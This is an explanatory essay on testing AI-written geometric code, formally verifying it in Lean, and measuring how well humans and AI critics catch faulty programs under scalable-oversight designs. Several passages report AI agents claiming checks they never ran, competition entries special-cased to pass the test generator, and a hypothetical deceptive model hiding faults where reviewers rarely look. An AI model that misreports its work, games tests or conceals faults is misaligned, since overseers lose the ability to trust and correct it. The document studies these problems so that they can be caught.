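| It applies the remedy wrongly | The code contains exact arithmetic or a robust predicate, but still fails |
| It reports success that it did not verify | The final message claims checks that the log of its commands does not contain |

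Here, a model "knows" a hazard if it can describe it when prompted. This is hard to measure because the answer depends on the prompt's wording. When Taldir and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B only the names of the six errors, it got an F1 score of 0.67. It scored 0.86 when the prompt included definitions, and 0.89 when it also had to explain each answer. A tester who used only the shortest prompt would have underestimated what the model knew. It therefore helps to ask about the hazard in several ways, and always in a separate session, since the question itself is a hint.

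#### Varying the prompt and the tools

The best way to separate the causes is to add two more conditions to the pair of prompts suggested earlier and run all the programs on the same hard inputs. With invented numbers for 100 programs per condition, the results might be:

| Condition | Programs that pass |
|---|---|
| Bare request for a convex hull function | 30 |
| The prompt requires exact results for all finite doubles | 80 |
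| The prompt also says to use exact arithmetic | 85 |
| The tester also supplies a correct exact orientation function | 97 |

The jump from 30 to 80 would mean the system can usually write an exact program but often doesn't unless asked. The 95% confidence interval for this difference is about 38 to 62 points, so 100 programs per condition are more than enough to detect it. If the pass rate had stayed at 30 until the prompt named exact arithmetic, lack of knowledge would be the likelier explanation. The rise from 80 to 85 could easily be chance, and reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take about 900 programs per condition. The step from 85 to 97 suggests that some programs contained faulty exact predicates. The last three failures must have another cause, such as careless rules for ties.

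Reading the code helps confirm that a remedy was applied wrongly, but looking for a library call isn't enough. Chen, Su and Cummings (2025), in *Assessing LLM code generation quality through path planning tasks*, asked six models to plan a route around rectangular obstacles using a Voronoi diagram, which divides a region according to which obstacle is nearest. None succeeded within five attempts. DeepSeek and Copilot imported a suitable library but never used it, and found their routes by a different method. The library accepts only points, so the programs would have had to place points along the sides of the rectangles, then remove the parts of the diagram inside the rectangles. These models are old, but the mistake is a useful warning, because a reviewer who searched the code for "Voronoi" would have found the word even though the library was never used.

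#### Varying the feedback

When a program fails, the tester can tell the system only that it failed, show it the input, or show it the input and explain why the checker rejected the output. If the system improves its program only when it sees the input, it probably could not find the weakness by itself. The final score must come from new inputs, because the system may have added a special case for the one it saw.

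More feedback doesn't always help. Nguyen and colleagues let the models revise each formula up to five times, showing them their earlier attempts with the resulting error and accuracy. Opus 4.8 improved 44.6% of the formulas with this feedback and 45.5% without it. One possible reason is that the feedback concerned accuracy, while many rewrites failed because they were no longer equivalent to the original. For a hull program, a message such as "the point (0.5, 0.5) lies outside your polygon" could be more useful than "wrong by 8 units" because it identifies the mistake.

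Unverified claims of success need a separate count because an agent can make them about a correct program as well as a wrong one. The tester can list every claim in the agent's final message, such as "handles all collinear inputs", and look in the log for a test that supports it. Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, in *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, collected eight reports from people who had used coding agents on scientific software, and found that the agents' own assessments were not reliable evidence that the work was complete. The agents did best when they could compare their results with an outside reference, such as the output of an older program. A tester could give an agent the hull checker as a reference, then see whether it runs the checker on difficult inputs and reports the failures, or runs it only on an easy input such as a square before declaring the task finished.

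### Will models simply memorise the remedy?

One objection to this approach is that AI models will memorize Shewchuk's predicates and pass. This is quite likely, since his C code and its ports, such as the Rust version on Docs.rs, are public. A model may not need to remember the code, because the Rust library *delaunay 0.7.8* provides exact predicates and symbolic perturbation. An earlier release, *delaunay 0.7.0*, included instructions for coding agents but no account of how much of the code they wrote.

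None of this is a problem for the user of a hull program. A good human programmer would also call a library or copy a proven routine, and a program that gives the right answer on every legal input is correct wherever the code came from. Memorisation matters only if we want to draw conclusions about other code, such as whether a system that handles rounding well in a hull program will also do so in a less familiar calculation.

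AI-written code can also call the right predicate but misinterpret its sign. The JavaScript port *robust-predicates* assumes a different direction for the y-axis than Shewchuk's C code, so the same three points give the opposite sign. If a model writes a gift-wrapping program that uses the JavaScript library but follows the C convention, the program returns the right corners in clockwise order. A test that compares only the sets of corners would accept this, but the checker described earlier rejects it if the specification asks for counterclockwise order.

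To find out whether a model has only memorised the fix for convex hulls, a tester needs the less familiar tasks suggested earlier, where rounding causes the same kind of error but the usual routine does not apply. One such task is to return every point in a list that is nearest to a given point. Suppose the given point is (0, 0) and the list contains (100000000, 1) and (100000000, 0). The squared distances are 10¹⁶ + 1 and 10¹⁶, but doubles of this size are 2 apart, so both come out as 10¹⁶. The obvious program therefore returns both points, even though only the second is nearest. None of the four predicates in the JavaScript port compares two distances, but a programmer who understands the problem can easily solve it with exact integers or fractions.

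Nguyen and colleagues took a similar precaution by building new formulas out of known ones, so that the models could not have seen the finished formulas or their repairs. A geometric test could combine steps in the same way, for instance by having the program find which of two crossing points lies further to the left. The program would have to compare the points without rounding them first.

The tester would run the hull task and the less familiar tasks with the same prompts and compare the pass rates. If a system passes 95% on hulls and 40% on the other tasks, even though exact solutions to all of them are equally short, it has probably learned the hull remedy without learning when else to use it. If it does equally well on both, the memorisation objection is much weaker, at least for tasks of this kind.

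## Asking for a proof instead of more tests

In the summer of 2026, a community of graphics-processor programmers held a public competition for fast QR factorization, which splits a matrix into two simpler ones. Some participants built their entries with coding agents. Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) audited the five highest-ranked programs in *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*. All five had passed every accuracy test in the competition. The researchers ran each program on 1,050 more test cases, using the competition's own generator and checker. The winner failed 155 of them, the fifth-ranked program failed 357 and the fourth-ranked failed only 3. The standard baseline routine failed none. Four of the five programs contained special code for the kinds of matrix the generator produces.

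A slightly smaller audit might have missed the three failures of the fourth-ranked program, and a larger one might find a failure in the baseline. A mathematical proof doesn't depend on the number of tests, because it covers every input that meets its assumptions. Proofs about programs used to take experts far longer to write than the programs themselves, but AI systems can now write many of them. The person who accepts the program still has some reading to do, though much less than before.

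### What a proof assistant checks

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step. Lean is both a proof assistant and a programming language, so one set of files can hold a program, a statement of what it should do and a proof of that statement.

Suppose an agent has to write a function that returns the larger of two non-negative whole numbers a and b. The specification could require that, for all a and b, the result

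- is at least a,
- is at least b, and
- equals a or b.

The agent writes the function and a proof that it meets all three conditions. Lean's *kernel*, its small proof checker, then checks whether each step follows from a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. A reviewer therefore doesn't have to read the proof. They don't have to read the function either, since any function that meets these conditions returns the right number.

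The reviewer does have to read the specification. Without the third condition, a function that returns a + b would satisfy it, and Lean would accept the proof. The reviewer should also settle the specification before the agent starts. In the Zstd experiment described earlier, agents that chose their own theorems mostly proved facts that had little to do with the likely bugs.

### Polygon intersection in one equation

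A programmer who posts as permute first published *Formally verified polygon intersection* on 30 May 2026. The program takes two polygons and returns the region they share. It allows holes, self-crossing outlines and overlapping edges. AI agents wrote the code and the proofs in Lean, and a human reviewer reads 87 lines. The central requirement is that the interior of the result equals the intersection of the two input interiors.

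The reviewer also has to read the definition of "interior". It uses the ray-crossing count described earlier, in which an odd number means that the point is inside. For example, take a square from (0, 0) to (4, 4) with a square hole from (1, 1) to (3, 3), and draw each ray to the right:

| Point | Edges crossed | Inside? |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 2) | Both sides of the hole and the right side of the square: 3 | Yes |
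| (2, 2) | The right side of the hole and of the square: 2 | No |
| (5, 2) | None | No |

Holes need no separate rule. Rays through corners do, and the one given earlier works here too.

No test can evaluate the equation completely, because it concerns every point in the plane. A tester can only sample points or write a long checker, which is why combining polygons looked like an unattractive test problem earlier. A proof can cover every point at once, so a short specification is enough even though no short checker exists.

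#### Why special cases defeat testing

The program uses exact fractions, so rounding can't affect its decisions. It can still mishandle special cases, as the following two L-shaped polygons show:

- A has the corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (2, 2), (1, 2), (1, 1), (0, 1).
- B has the corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2), (0, 2).

The region A and B share consists of two unit squares that touch at (1, 1). The polygons have three corners in common, and four pairs of edges partly overlap. No edge of A passes cleanly through an edge of B, because the edges meet only at corners or along overlapping stretches. A program that checks only for clean crossings finds none, and might report that one polygon contains the other or that they don't meet at all.

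Random polygons with arbitrary coordinates almost never look like this. In a later discussion, permute argued that fuzzing cannot find the special cases because they are too rare. That seems too strong, since drawing corners from a small grid produces many coincidences. But several coincidences can occur at the same corner, and even a good generator covers only some of the many possible combinations.

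### How much help the agents needed

When permute worked with Claude Opus 4.5, the model needed a full proof sketch. Opus 4.8 rebuilt the main theorem without hints in a few hours. This is one programmer's experience with one problem, and the comparison isn't entirely fair to the older model, because permute already knew the statement could be proved when Opus 4.8 tried it, so there was no risk of spending hours on a false one.

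Still, other results support the same conclusion. Fountoulakis and colleagues mention a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic's AI produced largely on its own in eleven days. Writing the proof is probably no longer the main obstacle for a problem like polygon intersection.

The three-dimensional version, which intersects two solids whose surfaces consist of triangles, followed in July 2026. According to permute's *Formally verified 3D CSG*, the implementation has more than 1,000 lines and the proofs more than 60,000, but the specification has only 93, six more than the two-dimensional version's. (CSG, or constructive solid geometry, builds complicated solids by combining simple ones.) The agent wrote the proofs autonomously, though permute guided it through a series of milestones.

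### Earlier proofs about polygons

To permute's knowledge, the two-dimensional program was the first formally verified implementation of polygon intersection. There was closely related work before it. A thesis, *A Layered Approach to Polygon Processing for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, includes the verification of an algorithm that overlays two networks of line segments. In 2021, Di Vito and Hocking published a proof about merging two polygons A and B into one polygon C, using NASA's preferred proof assistant, PVS. Their library, *Polygon Merge Algorithm*, proves two main statements:

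1. Every point in A or B is in C.
2. Every point in C is in A, in B or in one of the holes.

Both are necessary. An enormous rectangle around A and B would satisfy the first, and an empty result would satisfy the second.

The holes make this specification weaker than an exact union. If A and B are C-shaped and face each other with their ends overlapping, they enclose a gap, and the merged polygon may include it. That is acceptable if the polygons mark areas an aircraft must avoid, but wrong if they are used to calculate land area. Some of the library's results are also described as steps "toward" showing that the output is a valid simple polygon, which suggests this part was unfinished.

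The proof covers a mathematical description of the algorithm, which someone still has to turn into a program. NASA has a procedure for checking this step. *The MINERVA Software Development Process*, by Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle, proposes running the program and the verified algorithm on the same demanding test cases and comparing the results. The hard inputs described earlier would work well as test cases, because the verified algorithm supplies the right answers.

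### Proved correct but not what the user needs

The equation for polygon intersection fixes the interior of the result but not its outline. For the two L-shaped polygons, a program could return two separate squares or a single outline that visits (1, 1) twice, and both would have the right interior. A polygon would also have the right interior if it had an extra corner in the middle of a side, or a zero-width spike where the outline goes out and comes back along the same line. If the next program in the chain can't handle repeated corners or spikes, it may crash on a result that Lean has certified. The three-dimensional specification is stricter, since it determines the surface exactly and adds conditions on the triangles.

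Boundaries also need care. Two squares that share only an edge have no interior point in common, so their intersection is empty under this specification. Checking whether two plots of land touch requires a different one.

Replacing "intersection" with "union" in the equation doesn't work either. The union of two adjoining unit squares should be a 2 by 1 rectangle, whose interior includes the edge between the squares, except for its two endpoints. If interiors exclude edges, the union of the two squares' interiors leaves out that edge, so the rectangle doesn't satisfy the equation. For this reason, permute would define the union through solids that include their surfaces.

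#### When the definition is wrong

A mistake in the definitions can make a proof worthless. If the definition of "interior" accidentally gave every polygon an empty interior, a program that always returned nothing would satisfy the equation.

One safeguard is to prove familiar facts about the definition. *jordan pick*, a Lean library, proves Pick's theorem for simple polygons with whole-number corners: the area is I + B/2 − 1, where I is the number of whole-number points inside and B is the number on the boundary. The area here is that of the set of points the outline winds around. A 4 by 4 square has I = 9 and B = 16, so the formula gives the correct area, 16. If the definition made the interior empty, the area would be 0 and nobody could prove the theorem.

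Convex hulls show how easily a short definition can go wrong. In his slides, Bertot, in *Formal Verification of a Geometry Algorithm*, describes the hull as a sequence of points such that, for each edge, every other point lies to its left. This conveys the idea well, but it would be a poor complete specification for two reasons:

- A list that goes round a triangle twice satisfies it, because nothing forbids repeated corners.
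- If an input point lies in the middle of a hull edge, no list satisfies it, because that point is on the edge and not to its left.

An agent that tries to prove a program correct for all inputs will run into the second problem, because the statement it is trying to prove is false. It may never notice the first, because allowing more outputs only makes the proof easier. A reviewer should therefore focus mainly on wrong outputs that the specification would allow. The star and the other bad outputs suggested earlier for testing a hull checker are useful here too.

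Fountoulakis and colleagues use AI agents to review formal statements in a large Lean library of results from numerical analysis textbooks before any agent tries to prove them. The reviewers check separately whether the formal statement implies the textbook claim and whether the claim implies the statement. In more extensive reviews, one agent translates the statement back into ordinary mathematical prose without seeing the textbook, and another compares the translation with the textbook claim. This should catch many mistakes, but the team acknowledges that separate reviewers can still make the same mistake.

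A short specification may also be hard to read. One commenter on the three-dimensional project wrote that thousands of lines of bad code would probably be easier to understand than its 93-line specification. Someone who doesn't know the notation is no more able to approve the specification than the program.

### From fractions to doubles

Converting doubles to fractions is exact, but converting the resulting polygon back to doubles may round its vertex coordinates. The theorem then no longer applies to the polygon the user receives.

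This step also lies outside the verified code. In the three-dimensional demonstration, permute once saw what looked like holes in a solid. The verified part had worked correctly, but the code that converted its fractions to floating-point numbers for the graphics processor had overflowed. A user who knew about the proof might reasonably have believed that the solid had holes.

Speed is another drawback. The three-dimensional program spends most of its time evaluating predicates exactly, and permute expects it to be slower than Manifold, an established but unverified library. The specification sets no time limit, so even a much slower program would satisfy it. One commenter objected that verified geometry is of little practical use unless it runs on floating-point hardware. This is partly right, but permute suggests a floating-point filter, which could speed up the predicates without changing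 the output or the specification. The proof would then have to cover floating-point arithmetic.

#### Verified floating-point arithmetic

The established source of such facts is Flocq, a library for the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq). Flocq covers the standard operations at any precision and exceptional values such as infinities, according to *Towards Verified Compilation of Floating-point Optimization in Scientific Computing Programs* (2025).

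In June 2026, a commenter on the polygon project complained that Lean had nothing comparable. The gap has narrowed since. FloatSpec, which *FLoPS* (2026) lists among its sources, carries Flocq's theory over to Lean. Until August, Lean treated its built-in floating-point type as opaque, so proofs could not use its definition. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.33.0 announce a logical model of doubles, though the developers deliberately left a full library to others.

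*FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, September 2026) presents such a library. It includes a proof of Sterbenz's theorem, used earlier to explain why sign inversions need coordinates of different sizes. It also proves that each finite result is within half a rounding step of the exact value. Its verified software arithmetic is slow, taking 138.6 nanoseconds for a single-precision addition, compared with 34.1 for MPFR, an unverified library. A program can use the processor's own arithmetic instead, but the proofs do not cover machine instructions.

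For robust predicates, the nearest work seems to be Melquiond and Pion's formally certified floating-point filters, cited in *Formal study of plane Delaunay triangulation* (2010). NASA also lists a 2019 paper on a provably correct floating-point program for deciding whether a point lies inside a polygon. Some parts of Shewchuk's orientation test have their own proofs. For example, *FLoPS* cites a formal proof of the Veltkamp and Dekker method, which his code uses to find the rounding error of a product.

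A complete proof that Shewchuk's test is correct looks like a good task for an AI agent, because the specification takes one line: the computed sign equals the sign of the exact value. The theorem would have to assume, as Shewchuk does, that no operation overflows or underflows. Fountoulakis and colleagues make the same assumption in proving their error bounds for matrix calculations.

### What the reviewer still has to trust

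A Lean proof can depend on additional axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. If an agent added the axiom that rounding never changes the sign of an orientation test, it could prove the obvious hull program correct. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem relies on. The theorems in *jordan pick* use only Lean's three standard axioms, and a reviewer should ask about any others. If permute's program gained a filter whose proof relied on axioms about floating-point numbers, a person would have to read those axioms too.

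The kernel can contain mistakes too. Lean's release notes for version 4.34.0, from September 2026, describe three faults through which someone could prove a false statement, and hence any statement. An OpenAI researcher found them with the company's internal models, and the developers fixed them. All three required deliberately constructed input, so an honest proof is very unlikely to trigger one. But according to the notes, such faults matter for proofs from untrusted sources, and a reviewer who doesn't trust the agent should count it as one. Running a second, independently written checker helps, although one such checker accepted a false proof that exploited one of the faults.

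Finally, nobody has verified Lean's compiler, which translates the program into machine code. For floating-point operations, compiled programs replace the logical model with the processor's instructions. Lean's reference manual describes extensive tests that the two match, but no proof. Another commenter on the three-dimensional project pointed out that people already rely on compilers and processors. The proof removes the need to trust the 1,000 lines of geometry, where mistakes are much more likely.

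### Which problems have a short specification

According to permute, the approach is becoming practical for problems that someone can specify concisely. Some geometric and numerical problems meet this condition better than others:

| Problem | Short specification? | Short checker? |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of the orientation test | Yes | Yes, recompute the sign exactly |
| Convex hull | Yes | Yes |
| QR factorization | Yes, two error limits | Yes |
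| Polygon intersection in fractions | Yes | No |
| Polygon intersection rounded to doubles | Longer, because it must limit how far corners move and which edges may cross | No |
| Simplifying a coastline for a map | No, because it depends on what looks right | No |

For a convex hull, a proof may not be worth the trouble. The checker is short and tests almost exactly what the specification requires, so a user can run it on every output, even if the program is unproved and uses doubles. But if the checker rejects an output, the user has no hull. A proof is worth more when the software can't stop and wait for a person to step in, or when checking each result would take too long.

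Proofs are most useful for problems like polygon intersection computed with fractions, where the requirement fits on one line but a checker would be long and share many of the program's special cases.

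## Using these problems to measure reviewers

Most AI-written code comes without a proof, and someone still has to approve or reject it. An experimenter can use hull programs to test that reviewer as well as the code. The experimenter identifies the faulty programs with the exact checker, then compares its results with the verdicts of reviewers who haven't seen them.

### Supervising work that is hard to check

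*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines *scalable oversight* as the ability to supervise AI systems reliably even when they are better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. Methods for this are hard to test because nobody can tell whether the supervision worked without knowing whether the AI's work was right.

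In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which the AI is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable results from the AI without the experts' help, and the experts judge the results only at the end. In one of Cotra's examples, people without medical training try to get only good medical advice from a language model, which has absorbed far more medical research than any one doctor, along with a lot of nonsense. Doctors then check how well the participants did.

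Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they didn't need experts. Participants who could consult an unreliable chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. Each of the two tasks had only five participants, and the researchers left one person out of each group's results because that person had done better unaided than the model. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same roles to software, with a user who can't fully specify or check what they want, a model that drafts the requirements, and an expert who evaluates the outcome.

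Hull programs suit this design because the exact checker can replace the experts, and reading the code doesn't reveal the answer. The faults also occur naturally, so the experimenter doesn't have to plant them.

### An experiment with four kinds of help

The experimenter collects AI-written hull programs that pass a set of ordinary tests, then uses the checker and the hard inputs to sort them into sound and faulty. A program that passes every hard input may still be faulty, so a specialist should also read the programs labelled sound. Every reviewer gets the full specification, including the requirement that the result be exact for all finite doubles.

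The reviewers work in four groups:

| Group | What reviewers get besides the specification and the code | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reading alone | Nothing | How often people see the fault in the code |
| Ordinary tests | Tests that the program passes | Whether a clean run makes people approve more faulty programs |
| AI critic | A written review by an AI model | Whether people can tell good criticism from bad |
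| Checker | The exact checker, to run on inputs they choose | Whether people think of difficult inputs |

The checker may help less than expected. A reviewer who runs it on random points will see it accept everything, for the reasons given earlier. If the experimenter also supplies the hard inputs, the reviewer only has to read the result. A fifth group given both the checker and the hard inputs would show the best performance to hope for.

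Each reviewer should stay in one group, because someone who has watched the checker reject a program on nearly collinear points will look for the same fault in the next one. Each group needs about 100 judgements of faulty programs to reliably tell a detection rate of 40% from one of 60%. If each reviewer judges four faulty and four sound programs, that means 25 reviewers per group, and somewhat more in practice because one person's judgements tend to be alike. Eight programs is also about as many as people can manage. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports that participants in a pilot lost attention after ten tasks.

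All reviewers should also have the same information about where the code came from. The eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) treats this information as a separate variable. Its participants reviewed human-written Python files in which labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool, and the labeled passages differed between participants.

A reviewer's *detection rate* is the share of faulty programs they reject, and their *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound programs they reject. Both are needed, because a reviewer who rejects every program has a detection rate of 100%. If reviewers may answer "uncertain", the experimenter should report those answers separately.

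Reviewers should also estimate how likely each program is to be correct. Of the programs they give a 90% chance, about 90% should turn out to be correct.

A reviewer can also reject a faulty program for a bad reason, such as its variable names. To catch this, the experimenter can ask the reviewer for an input on which the program fails and confirm the failure with the checker. Few people will find the exact sixteen-digit coordinates by hand, so a description such as "three points almost on a line" should earn partial credit.

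### What an approval is worth

Suppose 30% of the programs are faulty, and reviewers detect 40% of these but also reject 10% of the sound ones. For 1,000 programs, the numbers are as follows:

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Sound | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Total | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |

Of the 810 approved programs, 180 are faulty, or about 22%. In general, if w is the share of faulty programs, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the faulty share of the approved programs is

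w(1 − d) / (w(1 − d) + (1 − w)(1 − f)).

The review reduced the share of faulty programs from 30% to 22% but also rejected 70 sound programs. Eliminating the false alarms would save those programs but lower the faulty share only to 20%. Doubling the detection rate to 80% would lower it to 9%, and getting below 5% would require a detection rate of about 89%. Reviewers whose confidence matched their results would be, on average, about 78% sure that a program they approved was sound.

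### What studies of reviewers have found

Nobody appears to have run this experiment on geometric code. Several studies have examined how well people and AI systems judge other kinds of code, and their results disagree widely.

The most encouraging result comes from *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a collection of correct and flawed solutions for research on scalable oversight. Its programming set, Python650, has 648 contest problems. Half come with a correct human solution and half with one into which GPT-4 had inserted a subtle bug. The team kept only bugs that the original tests exposed and GPT-4 failed to detect. Programmers with relevant expertise judged each solution and had to supply a failing test case if they thought it was wrong. They rejected 97.8% of the flawed programs and 0.9% of the correct ones.

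The programmers found it harder to explain what was wrong. In a related task, they judged written arguments about whether a program was correct. When an argument reached the wrong conclusion, their explanation of its mistake matched the reference explanation only 60% of the time. In the later conference version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) report 77% for the best AI model. When an argument reached the right conclusion for bad reasons, the programmers' explanations matched 26% of the time and the best model's 40%. The low agreement among experts suggests that some reference explanations were debatable.

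Python650 is probably a poor guide to hull programs, because ordinary tests can find every bug in it. The faulty hull programs in the experiment would all be ones that ordinary tests had missed.

Kaufman and Murali got much less encouraging results when they asked 86 Python programmers whether AI-written assertions correctly described what a function does. (An *assertion* is a line of code that stops the program if a stated condition is false.) The participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Experience made no measurable difference.

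One function reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The incorrect assertion skipped pairs of equal numbers, which are as close as numbers can be. Only 17.6% of those who saw it noticed the error. This is one of the most extreme results among the 26 functions, but it is also the one most like geometry, because the error concerns values that coincide exactly.

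#### Help from an AI critic

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested an AI critic. Twenty-nine developers produced 72 reviews of small programs, such as a stopwatch and a maze generator, with planted faults. They found a median of 50% of the faults whether or not they started from a review by GPT-4. When they had one, they kept most of its comments, concentrated on the lines it had flagged, and found hardly any further planted faults. They saved no time and were no more confident.

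In a third condition, the "AI" review secretly listed every planted fault, and the developers usually reported them all, so a sufficiently good critic would help. GPT-4's reviews mentioned only 42% of the faults on average, and a current model would probably find more. However, a critic that comments on naming and overlooks the orientation test could still draw attention away from the fault. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the AI's review only after they have submitted their own. In the hull experiment, this would also record each reviewer's verdict before and after they see the criticism.

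Kaufman and Murali's findings on written explanations support the same conclusion. Explanations that left out part of an assertion's meaning made people less accurate than exact explanations did, and more confident than they were with no explanation.

#### AI systems as reviewers

Companies increasingly use a second AI system to review code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 AI-written changes to Django, a Python framework for building websites. All the changes had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed the stronger tests described earlier. The models could read the project's code and run their own tests. Depending on the model and its effort setting, they approved 45% to 78% of the wrong changes and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones.

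Claude Opus 5.5 approved 67% of the wrong changes at low effort but 45% at high effort. At low effort, it approved 18 changes without any recorded reasoning, and 6 of those were wrong.

These error rates may be too high, because it is debatable which changes were wrong. After collecting the verdicts, Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels and changed 11. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, an AI model judged that the original request did not specify the behaviour that the failing test checked. Approving such a change may be reasonable. A hull experiment with a complete specification would largely avoid this problem.

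*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied the evidence that AI reviewers received about code changes in ten Python projects. With an organised but unchecked summary of possible gaps, GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the defective changes but also rejected 62% of the acceptable ones. When it also saw the results of the official tests, it made no mistakes on 122 changes. However, the same tests had determined which changes counted as defective, so GPT-4.1 only had to read the answer from the results. This condition corresponds to the hull group that gets both the checker and the hard inputs.

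Guo and colleagues then replaced the official tests with AI-generated ones that a real user could have. They kept a test only if the project failed it before the change. Rejecting changed code that still failed was right 82% of the time, but approving code that passed was right only 30% of the time. The complete system caught 76% of the defective changes but also rejected 66% of the acceptable ones. Most of the false rejections came from a small AI model that decided the cases the tests hadn't settled. If hull reviewers behave similarly, a checker without good inputs will help them reject some programs but give them little reason to approve any.

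#### Comparing the results

We can put the rates from three of these studies into the formula, again assuming that 30% of the items are faulty at the start:

| Reviewers | Faulty items rejected | Sound items rejected | Faulty share of approved items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers judging contest programs (Recchia and colleagues) | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Programmers judging assertions (Kaufman and Murali) | 49% | 26% | 23% |
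| Claude Opus 5.5, high effort (Shen and colleagues) | 55% | 6% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low effort (Shen and colleagues) | 22% | 6% | 26% |

The tasks differ too much to support a ranking of the reviewers. But the invented 22% is clearly not pessimistic for faults that the usual tests miss.

Very little of this evidence concerns numerical code. The test by Taldir and colleagues, described earlier, used numerical functions but no human reviewers. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) includes one small numerical case, a function that estimates interest rates between known values using linear interpolation, where the field's convention requires a logarithmic version. In all five runs, the AI reviewer flagged a sorting assumption instead and declared the function correct. Detection rates in the same experiments ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how much a reviewer had to know about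 the field.

### Would the results apply to other AI work?

Few people care about hull programs themselves, so the experiment is much more useful if its results also apply to reviewers of other AI work. One reason to think they do is that geometric programs have misled capable people, such as Beckert and colleagues with their claim about planar hulls, and Joe and Simpson with their algorithm for visible regions. General competence therefore isn't enough to prevent such mistakes. But these are anecdotes about authors, and we don't know how often reviewers are misled. A specialist in robust geometry would probably reject the obvious program within a minute, so the experiment is informative about competent people who lack one piece of specialist knowledge, as people who have to approve AI work often do.

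The subtlety of the faults is a weaker argument, because faults can be subtle in different ways. Of the 101 defective changes in Guo and colleagues' main set, 76 left out something the task required. A careful reviewer can find an omission by comparing the code with the request. The obvious orientation formula omits nothing and matches the textbook, so a reviewer who is good at finding omissions might still miss its rounding errors.

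A better argument for using these problems is that their correct answers are known. The dispute over Shen and colleagues' labels shows why this matters, since a reviewer's measured error rate can't be more reliable than the labels behind it. Known answers make the measurement more trustworthy, but they don't make the result apply beyond these problems.

#### A specialised fault with a known remedy

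The most obvious objection is that the experiment might only measure whether reviewers know one fact, that hull programs need exact predicates. Someone who learns this can score very well by rejecting every program that lacks them, while being no better at reviewing anything else.

The experimenter can make a library call a less reliable sign of correct code. Some faulty programs should call a robust predicate but pass it points they have already rotated and rounded, or misinterpret the sign it returns. Some correct programs should make no library call and do their arithmetic in fractions. The experimenter can also give half the reviewers a short briefing on rounding. If the briefing raises detection from 40% to 90%, the reviewers mainly lacked knowledge, and a checklist may be the best remedy. If it raises detection only to 50%, they have trouble applying what they know, which is more likely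 to affect their other work.

Even so, the objection is largely right about the detection rates themselves. Recchia and colleagues found that, when asked to explain errors, some AI models ranked in the opposite order on programming and scientific reasoning. A 40% detection rate on hull programs therefore can't be used to estimate the rate on database code, for example.

#### Honest mistakes and deliberate concealment

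Research on scalable oversight is partly about AI systems that might try to deceive their supervisors, but a rounding error in a hull program is normally unintentional. A deceptive system could put a fault where reviewers rarely look and add reassuring comments and tests. Recchia and colleagues similarly warn that the mix of errors in their own data may differ from what a deceptive model would produce.

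An experimenter could instruct a model to write a hull program with a hidden fault, such as dropping a corner only when some coordinate equals a particular number. The checker would still detect the wrong output if it occurred, but the hard inputs would almost certainly never trigger the fault. The method for sorting honest programs therefore doesn't work for deceptive ones, and the experimenter would know about the fault only because they had asked for it.

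The detection rate for honest mistakes doesn't seem to be a reliable upper limit on the rate for deliberately hidden faults, because hidden faults aren't always harder to find. For example, an unexplained constant in the middle of a hull program might look more suspicious than the obvious orientation formula. Results on honest mistakes therefore should not be used as evidence about deception in either direction.

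#### Work without an exact oracle

Most of what AI systems produce, such as a research plan or a summary of evidence, has no exact test of correctness. That is less of a problem for the experiment than it seems. Sandwiching needs a task where the experimenters can find out the truth, because supervisors elsewhere can't. People who review a hull program by reading it, looking at its passing tests or consulting an AI critic are in much the same position as someone reviewing a research plan.

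However, the objection is decisive for the group with the checker. If the checker raises the detection rate to 95%, that is a good reason to write checkers for other problems that allow them. It doesn't suggest that detection would improve for a research plan, because nobody can write a checker for one.

The order of the other three kinds of help seems most likely to carry over to other programs. A tester could check this by giving new reviewers the same kinds of help with different programs whose faults are known, such as the contest programs that AtCoder wrongly accepted. If passing tests make reviewers approve more faulty programs in both experiments, or if an AI critic improves detection in both, that result probably doesn't depend on geometry.
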